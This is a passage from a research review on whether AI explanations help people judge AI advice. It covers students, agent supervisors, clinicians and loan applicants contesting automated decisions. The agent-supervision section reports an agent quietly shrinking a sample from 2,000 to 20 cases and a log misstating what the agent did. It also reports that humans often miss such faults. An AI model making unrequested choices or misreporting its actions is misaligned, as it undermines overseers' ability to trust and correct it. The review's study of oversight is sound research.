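| Explanation by the model | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

This comparison is cleaner because the same model advised everyone. The advantage in overall accuracy is large and statistically significant, but the advantage in corrections is less certain. The paper prints the same test statistic for both, so one of the two is probably a copying error. The model's explanations also led to only nine more corrected answers out of 80 than the expert's.

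Cohen and colleagues suggest that verbal explanations suit verbal questions. A student who reads that an argument confuses correlation with causation can check this against the passage, but someone who reads a description of a visual pattern has to turn the words back into a picture before checking it.

The prompts also differed, which may matter just as much. For the puzzles, Claude explained only the answer it had chosen. For the LSAT questions, the researchers asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two about every option and presented its responses unedited. A student could then notice that the model's case for its own answer was weaker than what it had written about another option. This fits Fok and Weld's prediction about drawing the routes to all three maze exits, but doesn't test it, because the task, model and prompt all changed together.

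Probabilities were less useful on the LSAT questions because ChatGPT-5 often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer. On the puzzles, DCNet often spread its probability over several panels, which gave people a reason to be careful.

In 2020, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations gave people no benefit over a confidence figure on LSAT questions. The new result may differ because newer models write better explanations. But it rests on ten questions and small groups, so it needs repeating with more questions and larger groups.

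A cited source gives the reader something to check outside the model's own text, which even a good argument does not. This probably explains why clickable sources, unlike explanations, helped people tell right answers from wrong ones in the research by Kim and colleagues. But a source only helps people who open it, and some of the chatbot users that Yazan and colleagues studied never checked anything.

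General remedies for overreliance have had less success with language models. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested three ways of presenting a language model's advice, each meant to improve how people used it. The 400 participants answered LSAT questions or estimated quantities in images before seeing the advice. All three presentations reduced overreliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance, so people must have rejected more good advice too. In some conditions, they also became more confident after making the wrong decision about whether to follow the model.

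### How the reasoning is laid out

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared six formats in which a model can present the same reasoning. They had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, factual and logic problems in every format and kept the 27 that it got right in all six. They then planted a single error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, in some of the reasoning traces. Fifty people at the researchers' university each looked for errors in all six versions of one problem, some with a planted error and some without. They also rated the formats and picked a favourite.

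| Format | People who liked it best | False alarms on correct traces | Planted errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with no steps | 3 | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 11 | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Majority answer from several attempts | 0 | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan, then solution | 13 | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller problems | 11 | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template applied to the problem | 7 | 17.4% | 52.2% |

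Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer structured formats but check plain step-by-step reasoning better. They stress that false alarms were 2.7 times as common with a series of smaller problems as with plain steps. But each person judged each format only once in this part of the study, and the percentages work out to about five false alarms against two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The evidence for the preference is just as weak, since the favourite format beat plain steps by two votes.

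The figures for locating errors are more convincing. Plain steps and plans can be compared directly because both had errors planted only in the arithmetic and logic problems. The gap between them, 95.5% for plain steps against 57.1% for plans, is large even with only about 20 judgements of each. Other comparisons are harder to interpret because the researchers planted errors in the factual problems for only two formats, the series of smaller problems and the template. One possible reason for the gap is that a plan gives readers two things to read, and the error may be in the less interesting one.

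People's opinions of the formats were partly right. They most often chose the series of smaller problems as the easiest format for locating errors, and they located 90.5% of the errors in it. But the plan, their overall favourite, was among the worst formats.

Finding a planted error is easier to score than real checking, but it is a different task, because a language model's own mistake may be an omission, which leaves no faulty step to point to.

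### What people miss when they supervise agents

An agent is a language model that works through a task on its own, for example by searching the web, editing files and running programs. Users can follow a log of its steps or read its summary at the end. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners and found that they understood agents mostly from what they could see, such as outputs, changed files and reasoning traces. They used rough cues, including how risky or familiar the task seemed, to decide what to let an agent do.

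*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people supervise a coding agent. Each of 36 participants completed six Python tasks with the agent. In two of the six, the agent's code had a defect that passed the automatic checks. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects that passed the checks, and the rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

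These people's stated confidence was almost no guide to whether they had fixed the defect. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more informative, averaging 4.14 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. They also spent longer on the tasks where they succeeded (10.8 minutes against 5.8), although some of that time must have gone on the repair. They went without typing for 62% of the time when they fixed the defect and 43% when they missed it, so a system that treated typing as a sign of attention would have underrated the careful readers.

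More skilled programmers tended to do better. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with agents was not associated with better results.

Seeing the agent fail may make people more careful for a while. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the checks had visibly failed on the previous task, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the drop needs confirming.

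Surveys are likely to understate the problem, because some people may have experienced a failure without noticing it. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), people who said they had not experienced a particular kind of failure, but thought it plausible, rated it as harder to notice than did people who said they had experienced it.

### Listing the choices an agent made

An agent makes many choices that nobody asked it to make. A researcher interviewed for *Atlas* (2026) discovered by accident that an agent had limited a sample to 20 cases instead of 2,000. Users can't easily object to a choice they haven't thought of, and in *Agentic Path Maps* (2026), participants rarely came up with specific alternatives to an agent's data analysis on their own. So showing people a list of these choices seems like an obvious improvement.

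*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people using an agent that operates a web browser, with 12 people in each study. In the first, people used the agent's ordinary log, which many found long and repetitive. The person and agent together got the wrong answer in ten of 12 attempts to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. One participant believed a log entry recording that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, when the cart contained two.

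The second study compared three ways to summarise finished tasks. People found the most errors with a summary organised around what the task required, and the fewest with a flowchart of what the agent had done. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent had followed a reasonable process.

In the third study, a new interface listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster, by a standardised difference of 0.65, but their accuracy improved by only 0.18, which the researchers do not consider meaningful. Among people who missed an error, those using the new interface were more confident that the agent was right than those using the old one (0.85). The study had 12 participants, so none of these estimates is precise, and the last is based only on the errors people missed. The pattern is still worrying, because a list of assumptions may look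 complete even though the agent can include only those it recognises as assumptions.

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tests whether separate monitoring software can find important choices that an agent didn't show its user, along with evidence the user could check. A good score would show that the software can find these choices, but it would still take a user study to show that people respond to them sensibly.

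People may simply approve whatever is on the list. One researcher in *Atlas* reported taking the agent's top recommendation 80% of the time when it set out the options with reasons. This could be good judgement or overreliance, depending on how often the recommendation was right, which we can't tell from a self-report. In *Agentic Path Maps*, people responded differently to seeing the results of alternative analyses. Seven became less certain of the result, as a statistician would hope, but five settled on the middle result, four looked for the one correct analysis, and one chose the analysis closest to their own beliefs.

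A fair test would plant a bad choice in some of an agent's work and give randomly chosen users either an ordinary summary or a list of the choices the agent made. It would need to record how often people reversed the bad choice, how often they reversed a good one, and how long they took.

Another approach is to involve people while the agent is working. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* reports that 16 people using an agent that let them intervene at each step found errors that a review at the end would have missed. This makes sense when someone cares about the spreadsheet and has time to build it with the agent, but much of the appeal of agents is that people can do something else meanwhile. Even when an agent stops for approval, people may not read what they approve. In a company experiment reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*,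 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands.

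## Clinicians: what tests with medical professionals show

Medicine is probably the field where researchers have tested explanations most often on trained professionals. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations from AI systems that read medical images. Trust or confidence rose in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly. Diagnostic performance improved in 23 of 34, while six had mixed results, four found no effect and one found harm. The review's results look much better than the tiny average benefit in experiments across all fields, but most of the difference may come from how it counted them.

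### What a count of positive studies leaves out

The review compared clinicians who had explained AI advice with a baseline of either AI without explanations or no AI. In one of the 23 positive studies, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They got 82.5% right on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap. The prediction added 5.2 points and the heatmap another 0.8, which is about seven answers out of 875 and was not statistically significant. When the heatmap led neurosurgeons to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time.

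Counting also ignores the size of each improvement and gives a study of four clinicians the same weight as one of 45. About two-thirds of the 51 studies had ten clinicians or fewer. Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias, and their summaries describe effects on diagnosis for three of those eight. The heatmaps gave the neurosurgeons no significant benefit. In a breast cancer study, 28 clinicians became less accurate as the explanations became more detailed. In an emergency department, 45 doctors did not change their diagnoses. Haag's synthesis also found larger benefits in weaker studies.

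The review favours explanations based on examples over heatmaps, but the evidence is thin. In the largest supporting study, 118 participants trusted and liked counterfactuals more than two kinds of heatmap, but they weren't medical experts. Two studies that found better diagnoses had 10 and 16 participants. These results justify a larger test with doctors but don't yet justify changing hospital software.

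### Trust among clinicians

Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, found ten studies of how explanations affect clinicians' trust. Explanations raised trust in five and had no significant effect in three. In the other two, the effect depended on the explanation. This is another vote count that includes weak studies. One had two doctors, and another did not clearly report how many clinicians took part.

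A larger experiment suggests that clinicians' trust may depend little on how good the AI is. In *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI* (Ríos-Díaz, 2026), 275 Spanish health professionals rated 16 imaginary AI systems. Whether the system explained itself had an effect of 0.63 on trust, compared with 0.10 for its stated accuracy. The comparison depends on how widely the accuracy figures varied between scenarios, because a small difference in accuracy should have a small effect. Still, a hospital that judged systems by its staff's trust could easily choose a well-explained but mediocre one.

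Asking clinicians whether an explanation is useful is not a reliable way to learn how much it influences them. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) cite research by Nagendran and colleagues that found no correlation between how useful people said explanations were and how much the explanations influenced them.

### A deliberately biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations would protect clinicians from a model that was systematically wrong, such as one that overestimated the chance of pneumonia in every elderly patient. The participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each saw nine written vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease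 each were to be the cause.

Two of the cases came without AI to measure the clinicians' unaided accuracy, HealthDay (2023) reported. Six others came with an AI prediction. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations with the predictions and 231 to see predictions alone. The explanations were based on the patients' images.

In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points over the unaided baseline when they saw the normal model's predictions with explanations. It fell by 11.3 points when they saw the biased model's predictions, and the paper reports that explanations did not mitigate the harm. The result for the biased model is better evidence about explanations, because the 4.4-point gain includes the effect of the predictions themselves, while the biased-model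 result compares randomly assigned groups who received the same kind of bad advice with and without explanations.

An explanation can show a doctor that a model is biased only if the doctor looks at the explanation and it highlights something the doctor would recognise as irrelevant. Ud Din and colleagues mention an eye-tracking study in which doctors paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe. They also describe an experiment with 92 radiologists in which heatmaps, with or without numerical details, did not reduce overreliance on wrong suggestions.

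Jabbour said in Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that developing better explanation tools will take a lot more work. Better tools might help, but hospitals should also test models for bias before clinicians use them, since such testing doesn't depend on every doctor noticing the bias under pressure.

### Annotated brain scans

*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a trial in *The Lancet Digital Health* that had a more positive result. This appears to be the same trial that *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) described, since the design and the number of participants match. Fifty radiologists and 75 novices (other doctors and medical trainees) looked for bleeding inside the skull on 50 head CT scans. They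 reviewed every scan in three separate sessions, in random order: once without AI, once with the AI's prediction, and once with the prediction and annotations on the scan. The AI was right on 80% of the scans.

Gaube and colleagues report that annotated advice reduced underreliance and improved performance, especially on difficult scans that showed bleeding. When the annotated advice was right, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high as without AI (95% interval 1.49 to 2.28). At that ratio, a clinician who would get 80% right alone would get 88% right with the advice. But this comparison includes the effect of the prediction itself and leaves out the scans on which the AI was wrong. The published summaries give no accuracy figure for the annotations alone.

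Clinicians made more mistakes by rejecting right advice than by accepting wrong advice, partly because the AI was right on 40 scans and wrong on ten. If they had rejected right advice at the same rate as they accepted wrong advice, they would have made four times as many mistakes by rejecting it. Underreliance also seems to be common elsewhere in medicine. *Calibrating Reliance* reports on more than 300 medical professionals in six simulated settings. AI advice raised their accuracy by only two points, and ignoring good advice was a bigger problem than following bad advice. They had to answer before they saw the advice, though, which may have exaggerated the problem.

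The results from the brain scans and the biased model don't contradict each other. An annotation can lead a doctor to accept a correct prediction they would otherwise have rejected, as the heatmaps did for the radiologists in Senoner's experiment. None of these three experiments shows that explanations help clinicians catch an AI's mistakes. Some studies with positive results couldn't have shown this. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, for example, all the advice was correct, so there were no mistakes to catch.

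### When two explanations disagree

Different explanation methods can give different reasons for the same prediction because they calculate the importance of each input differently. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, asked seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care what they would do when two methods disagreed. The software predicted patients' deterioration up to eight hours ahead. For each of two patients, the clinicians saw the three factors that each method ranked as most important to the prediction.

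For one patient, only one of the two methods listed the vital sign that had triggered the alarm. For the other, both listed it but ranked it differently. Most of the clinicians were untroubled by these differences. Twelve of the 14 said in interviews that they would use an explanation as a prompt to review the patient, along with everything else they knew. Three said that different explanations could lead to the same decision. One senior nurse would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great".

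This attitude is sensible when an alert only prompts someone to check on a patient. Disagreement between the methods would matter more if the treatment depended on the reason for the alert, for instance if one method pointed to an infection and the other to blood loss.

The clinicians' tolerance of disagreement between explanations depended on the alerts being accurate, which nobody on a ward knows in advance. Because the predictions were right for both patients, the study can't show whether such disagreement would help clinicians spot a false alarm. Clinicians might instead believe whichever explanation they liked better. Twelve of the 14 clinicians linked trust to agreement with their own thinking, and a senior neonatal doctor preferred one method because it "fits with my ground truth". A doctor who chooses between explanations this way is reassured when they may need a second opinion.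 An experiment could test this by including false alarms and varying whether the explanations agree.

### Doctors and patients

Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, showed 39 American nurses and doctors three kinds of explanation for five high-risk patients. The clinicians rated their agreement that the explanation increased their trust on a scale from −2 to 2, and the average was 0.54 for feature attributions, 0.37 for counterfactuals and 0.30 for if-then rules. Attributions also led them to change their ranking of the patient's most important features more often. But the researchers had added any features from the other two explanations to each attribution chart, so the charts showed five to seven features while the counterfactuals showed three to five. The clinicians may have responded partly to the extra information.

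Other studies found the same preference, though. Clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians' Voice* (2024) tended to prefer feature scores, and one objected that a counterfactual amounts to looking at a different patient. In *Exploring Commonalities in Explanation Frameworks* (2024), doctors liked feature-importance graphs best for themselves but valued counterfactuals for helping patients understand and follow their treatment. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that doctors and people standing in for patients both valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the stand-ins were more satisfied with counterfactuals.

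The difference makes sense if doctors mainly want to know what is wrong now and patients want to know what they could change. But a counterfactual shows what would change the model's prediction, which may not be safe to do. In an example from Brown and colleagues, the predicted risk falls if several measurements change, including a reduction in the oxygen the patient is receiving. The model has learned that patients on a lot of oxygen tend to be very ill. Any doctor would know that turning down the oxygen could kill the patient, but a patient or relative might not.

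Explanations also affect the decisions of doctors and lay people differently. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025) tested 153 primary care doctors and 623 lay people on images of skin conditions. Some saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence. Others also saw similar images, a heatmap or an explanation by a language model. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026), every kind of explanation made lay people more accurate, largely because they deferred to the AI. The language model's explanations made lay people more confident even when the AI was wrong. Doctors were better at resisting wrong advice and did best without an explanation.

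The two groups had different tasks, which may partly explain these results. Lay people judged whether moles were cancerous, while doctors listed possible diagnoses. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* quotes the lead author as saying that the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner. These results fit the claim about beginners better than the claim about experts.

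### Seniority, time pressure and responsibility

Some of the Australian clinicians expected junior staff to need explanations more than senior staff, and Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter less as people get used to a system. Their conclusion is plausible, but they interviewed each clinician only once, about a prototype, and didn't watch anyone use the software for months.

Experiments suggest, but do not establish, that a clinician's expertise affects whether explanations help. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a study of X-rays in which annotations made 117 emergency and internal medicine doctors more accurate (p = 0.042) but did not significantly help 106 radiologists (p = 0.12). Those p-values are too close to show that the groups responded differently. A clinician's role may also matter. In a study by Brown and colleagues, doctors considered explanations more important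 after using them, while nurses' opinion did not change, perhaps because nurses more often follow a set protocol.

Busy clinicians may not read explanations. In interviews that Rosenbacke and colleagues summarise, doctors and pharmacists who prescribe cancer drugs skipped explanations that delayed a decision or seemed redundant. Half of the Australian participants wanted explanations to be simple, concise and optional. Optional explanations save time, but a confident mistake is most likely to get through when a doctor already feels sure and so has little reason to open one.

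Legal responsibility could influence doctors more than an explanation does. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports research suggesting that doctors who disagree with AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. If doctors believe this, they have a reason to accept advice they doubt. Mingels and Penders (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, re-analysed interviews with eight Dutch clinicians, who said they had little legal or organisational support for dealing with an AI's errors. One junior doctor in the Australian study worried that AI tools would become "bargaining chips" between clinical teams, because people trust data in black and white over a colleague's intuition. Participants in vignette studies can overrule the AI without having to justify their decision to a colleague or a court.

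### From simulated cases to the ward

Only four of the 51 imaging studies took place in clinical practice or something close to it, and their results differ. In one, 45 emergency doctors saw predictions and heatmaps for chest X-rays during the COVID-19 pandemic and did not change their diagnoses, although the model was accurate. Another found that diagnosis improved significantly at three medical centres. A third mainly found that 46 clinicians at six hospitals considered explanations of pregnancy ultrasounds useful.

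The emergency doctors' result is hard to interpret because they may have ignored the AI, or may already have reached the right diagnosis from the patient's symptoms and other tests. A vignette removes most of these alternative explanations, but the clinicians in Jabbour's study couldn't examine the patient again, order another blood test or ask a colleague to look at the X-ray. Any of these might have reduced the 11-point loss from the biased model, though interruptions and a full waiting room might have increased it.

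Simulated cases are therefore good evidence that a biased model can mislead clinicians even when its predictions come with explanations, but poor evidence of how often this would happen in a hospital. They are even weaker evidence about long-term use. Ud Din and colleagues found no study that examined whether clinicians learned over time when to trust the AI, and almost none that measured effects on patients. A hospital that already uses such a system could learn more by showing clinicians predictions alone in some randomly chosen wards and predictions with explanations in others, then comparing missed diagnoses, unnecessary tests and patients' health over several months.

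## People affected by a decision: understanding it and appealing

After a bank refuses a loan, the applicant can either change something and apply again or try to get the decision overturned. The applicant has no AI advice to weigh up, because the bank has already decided.

### Two responses to one refusal

Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan partly because her file shows a €6,000 debt that belongs to someone with the same name. The refusal letter reads, "You would have been approved with €3,000 more income." This counterfactual is true, because the model would have approved her with that income even with the debt on file. If she acts on it, she may spend a year raising her income to get a loan she already qualified for. "You would have been approved without the €6,000 debt" is also true and would have revealed the mistake immediately, but software that searches for the smallest change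 may never produce it.

The first counterfactual helps a person seek recourse, and the second helps them contest the decision. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that the two also differ in whose interests are at stake. Someone seeking recourse assumes the refusal was correct, and the bank loses nothing by giving them good advice. But when someone contests a refusal, assuming it was wrong, the bank may prefer that nobody finds the error.

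Advice based on a counterfactual can fail even when it concerns something the person can change, because counterfactuals tend to treat each fact as independent of the others. The woman might earn €3,000 more by changing jobs, but if the model also considers how long she has been with her employer, the move could hurt her application as much as the raise helps it. Good advice should also make her more likely to repay the loan, not just to get it. Researchers could test recourse by following people who took the advice and recording whether they got the loan and repaid it, but none of the studies described below did this.

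### What an appeal requires

Contesting a decision takes several steps, and an explanation can help with each of them only in part.

| Step | What an explanation can contribute | What the person still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Learning that AI was used | A plain statement of the fact | To receive it and read it |
| Understanding the grounds | The factors that counted, and in which direction | To know which grounds are legitimate |
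| Spotting an error | The data the model used | To know the correct data |
| Finding evidence | The fact to disprove | A document that disproves it |
| Deciding to act | An idea of how strong the case is | Time, confidence and some hope of success |
| Being heard | A specific claim for a reviewer to check | A reviewer with the power to change the decision |

If 80% of the wrongly refused applicants who reached each step got through it, only about 26% would get through all six. So an excellent explanation may have little effect on the number of corrected decisions if people get stuck at other steps.

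People need legal knowledge mostly to understand their grounds for appeal, since they may not realise that a reason they were given is unlawful. Whether they decide to act depends mostly on how much time they have and whether they believe they can succeed. An appeal is worth making when the chance of winning, multiplied by the value of a new decision, outweighs the time and money it takes. Someone who expects the bank to ignore their appeal over a small loan would be sensible to give up, even with a strong case. None of the experiments below varied legal knowledge or the time an appeal takes, so we can learn little from them about people who lack legal knowledge or time.

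### What the law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to contest certain decisions based solely on automated processing. *Automated credit assessment* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2025) summarises the Court's ruling of 27 February 2025 on what they must be told. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused to give a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

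The EU's top court ruled in a credit-scoring case that the company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. It might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, so the Court left room for counterfactual explanations. A company that wants to protect a trade secret has to raise this with a regulator or a judge, who then balances its interests against the customer's, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025).

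The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes based on a high-risk system's output. The explanation must cover the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. An amendment in July 2026 left it unclear when this right starts to apply. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the date for the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is outside the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, so a loan applicant could argue that it already applies. A lender could reply that Article 86 covers only systems classified as high-risk under that chapter, and that the classification has not yet taken effect.

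A US lender that refuses an applicant after relying on a credit report must give the principal reasons. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, it must also name the agency that supplied the report and tell the applicant about the rights to get a free copy and dispute mistakes. For the woman with someone else's debt on her file, a copy of the report would be more useful than advice about her income.

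### What counterfactuals can support

Counterfactuals are easy to produce, and most people can understand them. Wachter and colleagues wrote in their 2017 proposal that counterfactuals "could be helpful for contesting decisions", and discussed giving people several different ones. These modest claims hold up well for some kinds of appeal.

Discrimination is the clearest example. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected for low-skill service jobs after personality tests. If he would have got an interview with a better test score, he can argue that the test excluded him because of an illness that didn't affect his work. If a better score would have made no difference, that argument fails. Behm would still have to show that his illness caused the low score, but "you would have been offered an interview if you were white" might be sufficient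 by itself. (Nobody can run that query on a model that doesn't take race as an input, and finding out whether postcodes stand in for race is a job for auditors.)

A counterfactual can also show someone that a generally sound pattern doesn't fit them. In an invented example from Huang and Grote, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and he learns that it wouldn't have predicted this if he weren't vegan. Vegan diets often contain little iron, so the pattern is reasonable. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. He can work out from the counterfactual what to object to, if he knows enough medicine to see the connection.

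The main problem is getting the right counterfactual. Those that help an appeal often concern things people can't change, such as race or sex, while those that help with recourse must concern things they can change, so one counterfactual will rarely serve both purposes. Combinations also matter, because a model might still reject an applicant if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if both were. Checking every combination of two characteristics, with one alternative for each, takes three counterfactuals, and five characteristics take 31. A company that chooses which counterfactuals to disclose can pick true ones that don't embarrass it.

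Counterfactuals are a poor way to find mistakes in the data. Huang and Grote imagine a mortgage applicant whom a bank refuses because its records overstate her debt-to-income ratio. She would notice the error if the counterfactual happened to mention that ratio, but it might mention something else. The bank could find the error more simply and reliably by showing her its record and asking whether it is correct.

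Huang and Grote suggest letting people put a limited number of their own "what if" questions to the model, with a case worker to help them choose. Without a limit, someone could collect enough answers to reconstruct the model or infer private information. The proposal would give people more control but cost much more than a sentence in a letter, and it needs testing. Researchers could plant the same errors in several files and compare how many people find them when given one counterfactual from the bank, five questions of their own, or a copy of their data.

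### Evidence strong enough to reverse a decision

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) make a broader criticism in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. They prove that even an explanation that conflicts with a correct intuition about how the model should behave shows only that there is an error somewhere near the applicant's case.

Suppose a counterfactual explanation shows that €100 more income would have got an applicant the loan. The applicant objects that the model should treat them the same as someone so similar. If that is right, the model is wrong about one of the two, but its mistake may be approving the person with €100 more. The objection may also be wrong, because small differences sometimes matter. For example, a bank can reasonably lend to someone aged 18 and refuse an otherwise similar person aged 17.

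LIME's simple formulas support an even weaker conclusion. A formula might show that asking for a larger loan improves the chance of approval, which seems backwards. The model's estimate is then wrong for some similar application, but perhaps not by enough to change any decision. Freiesleben and colleagues reach a similar result for Anchors, a method that finds an if-then rule under which the decision almost always stays the same.

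They propose three kinds of evidence that could justify a reversal:

- wrong data, where correcting the error changes the model's decision;
- facts the model did not consider, such as the drafts of an essay that a student is accused of having written with AI;
- disagreement between equally good models.

Models can disagree because developers make arbitrary choices when they train them. Suppose a bank trains 100 equally good models that differ only in such choices, and 70 refuse an applicant while 30 approve. Whichever decision is correct, at least 30 of the models are wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this applicant. That is a good reason to have someone review the case, but it seems too weak to reverse the decision by itself, since the bank can reply that most of its models refused the applicant.

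An applicant has the strongest grounds for appeal when the bank used wrong data. The bank already relies on its model, so it can hardly object to the model's answer once the data are correct. To make this argument, the applicant needs to see the data and find out what the model would decide with the right values. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that people in the EU may already have legal rights to this kind of evidence, but acknowledge that providing it could be costly and expose company secrets.

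The proof leaves room for ordinary explanations to be useful in appeals. It concerns what would justify reversing a decision, while Huang and Grote ask only whether the evidence is enough to trigger a review. A strange explanation might be evidence of an error without proving one, and researchers would have to measure how strong that evidence is. The proof also does not cover discrimination, where a counterfactual can be direct evidence about the decision in question. An explanation that lists the data the model used can reveal a false entry, whatever method produced the explanation.

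### Perceived fairness and the chance to appeal

Most experiments on affected people measure whether a decision seems fair. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, told 267 people about Kim, a fictional applicant whom a bank had refused a loan. Each person read one of 24 versions of the story, which differed in four ways:

- whether Kim learned how much each factor counted and what would have led to approval;
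- whether a bank employee checked cases in which the algorithm had low confidence;
- whether Kim could not appeal, could object and add information, or could ask a different person to decide afresh;
- whether the loan was for a house or a holiday.

Explanations made people rate the information Kim received as fairer, and the chance to appeal made them rate the process as fairer, both by a large amount. Human oversight had no detectable effect, and the data were about seven times as likely if oversight made no difference as if it did. That result may not apply to stronger oversight, because the employee in the story checked only some cases. How fair people found the decision overall was also more closely related to their rating of the process than to their rating of the information. A bank that wants its decisions to seem fair may therefore gain more from offering a right of appeal than from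 giving a better explanation.

But even when Kim could appeal, people did not think Kim had much say. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated Kim's ability to express a view at −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 with the chance to object, and −0.65 with a new decision by a person. Their ratings of Kim's influence over the outcome were also below zero in all three versions. If real applicants feel the same way, many will see little point in appealing.

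In a preliminary study by the same team, 28 of 58 people said they would contest the factors behind the decision or their weights, and ten would contest the use of AI. Telling people what income would have changed the decision does not help with either objection. In *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Yurrita, Balayn and Gadiraju (2023) propose also explaining the choices behind the system, such as why its developers used a particular source of data. They have not yet tested this on anyone.

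Explanations don't always make people more accepting of a decision. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment, *There Is Not Enough Information* (Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski, 2022), explanations improved people's ratings of the information but also led them to question how the bank used different factors. Neither experiment shows whether people were right to accept or question the decision, because neither recorded whether they could tell a right refusal from a wrong one.

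### Understanding or pacification

The same difficulty affects a recent study by University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin, described in ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*. The researchers asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read a general explanation of how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation.

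When people got an explanation, their confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 to 4.22 on a seven-point scale, and their emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. Their intention to appeal fell from 5.26 without an explanation to 4.46 with a general one and 4.33 with a specific one. The researchers attribute most of the increase in trust to people feeling respected.

People who understand that a ruling is correct have a good reason not to appeal. But an explanation can also pacify people, making them accept a ruling they should have challenged. The total number of appeals can't distinguish these effects. Imagine 100 refused applicants, 20 of whom the bank refused by mistake:

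| | No explanation | Explanation that informs | Explanation that pacifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals against the 80 right refusals | 40 | 22 | 32 |
| Appeals against the 20 wrong refusals | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| All appeals | 50 | 40 | 40 |

Both explanations cut appeals by a fifth. The first nearly doubles the number of wrongly refused people who appeal, and the second reduces it.

In the Dublin results, the general explanation lowered people's intention to appeal almost as much as the specific one, although it contained nothing about their own case. This suggests that people were not mainly judging the merits of the ruling. A polite placebo explanation might have had a similar effect, but the study did not include one. People given explanations still leaned slightly towards appealing on average, and they might act quite differently after losing a real case.

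### A test with decisions known to be wrong

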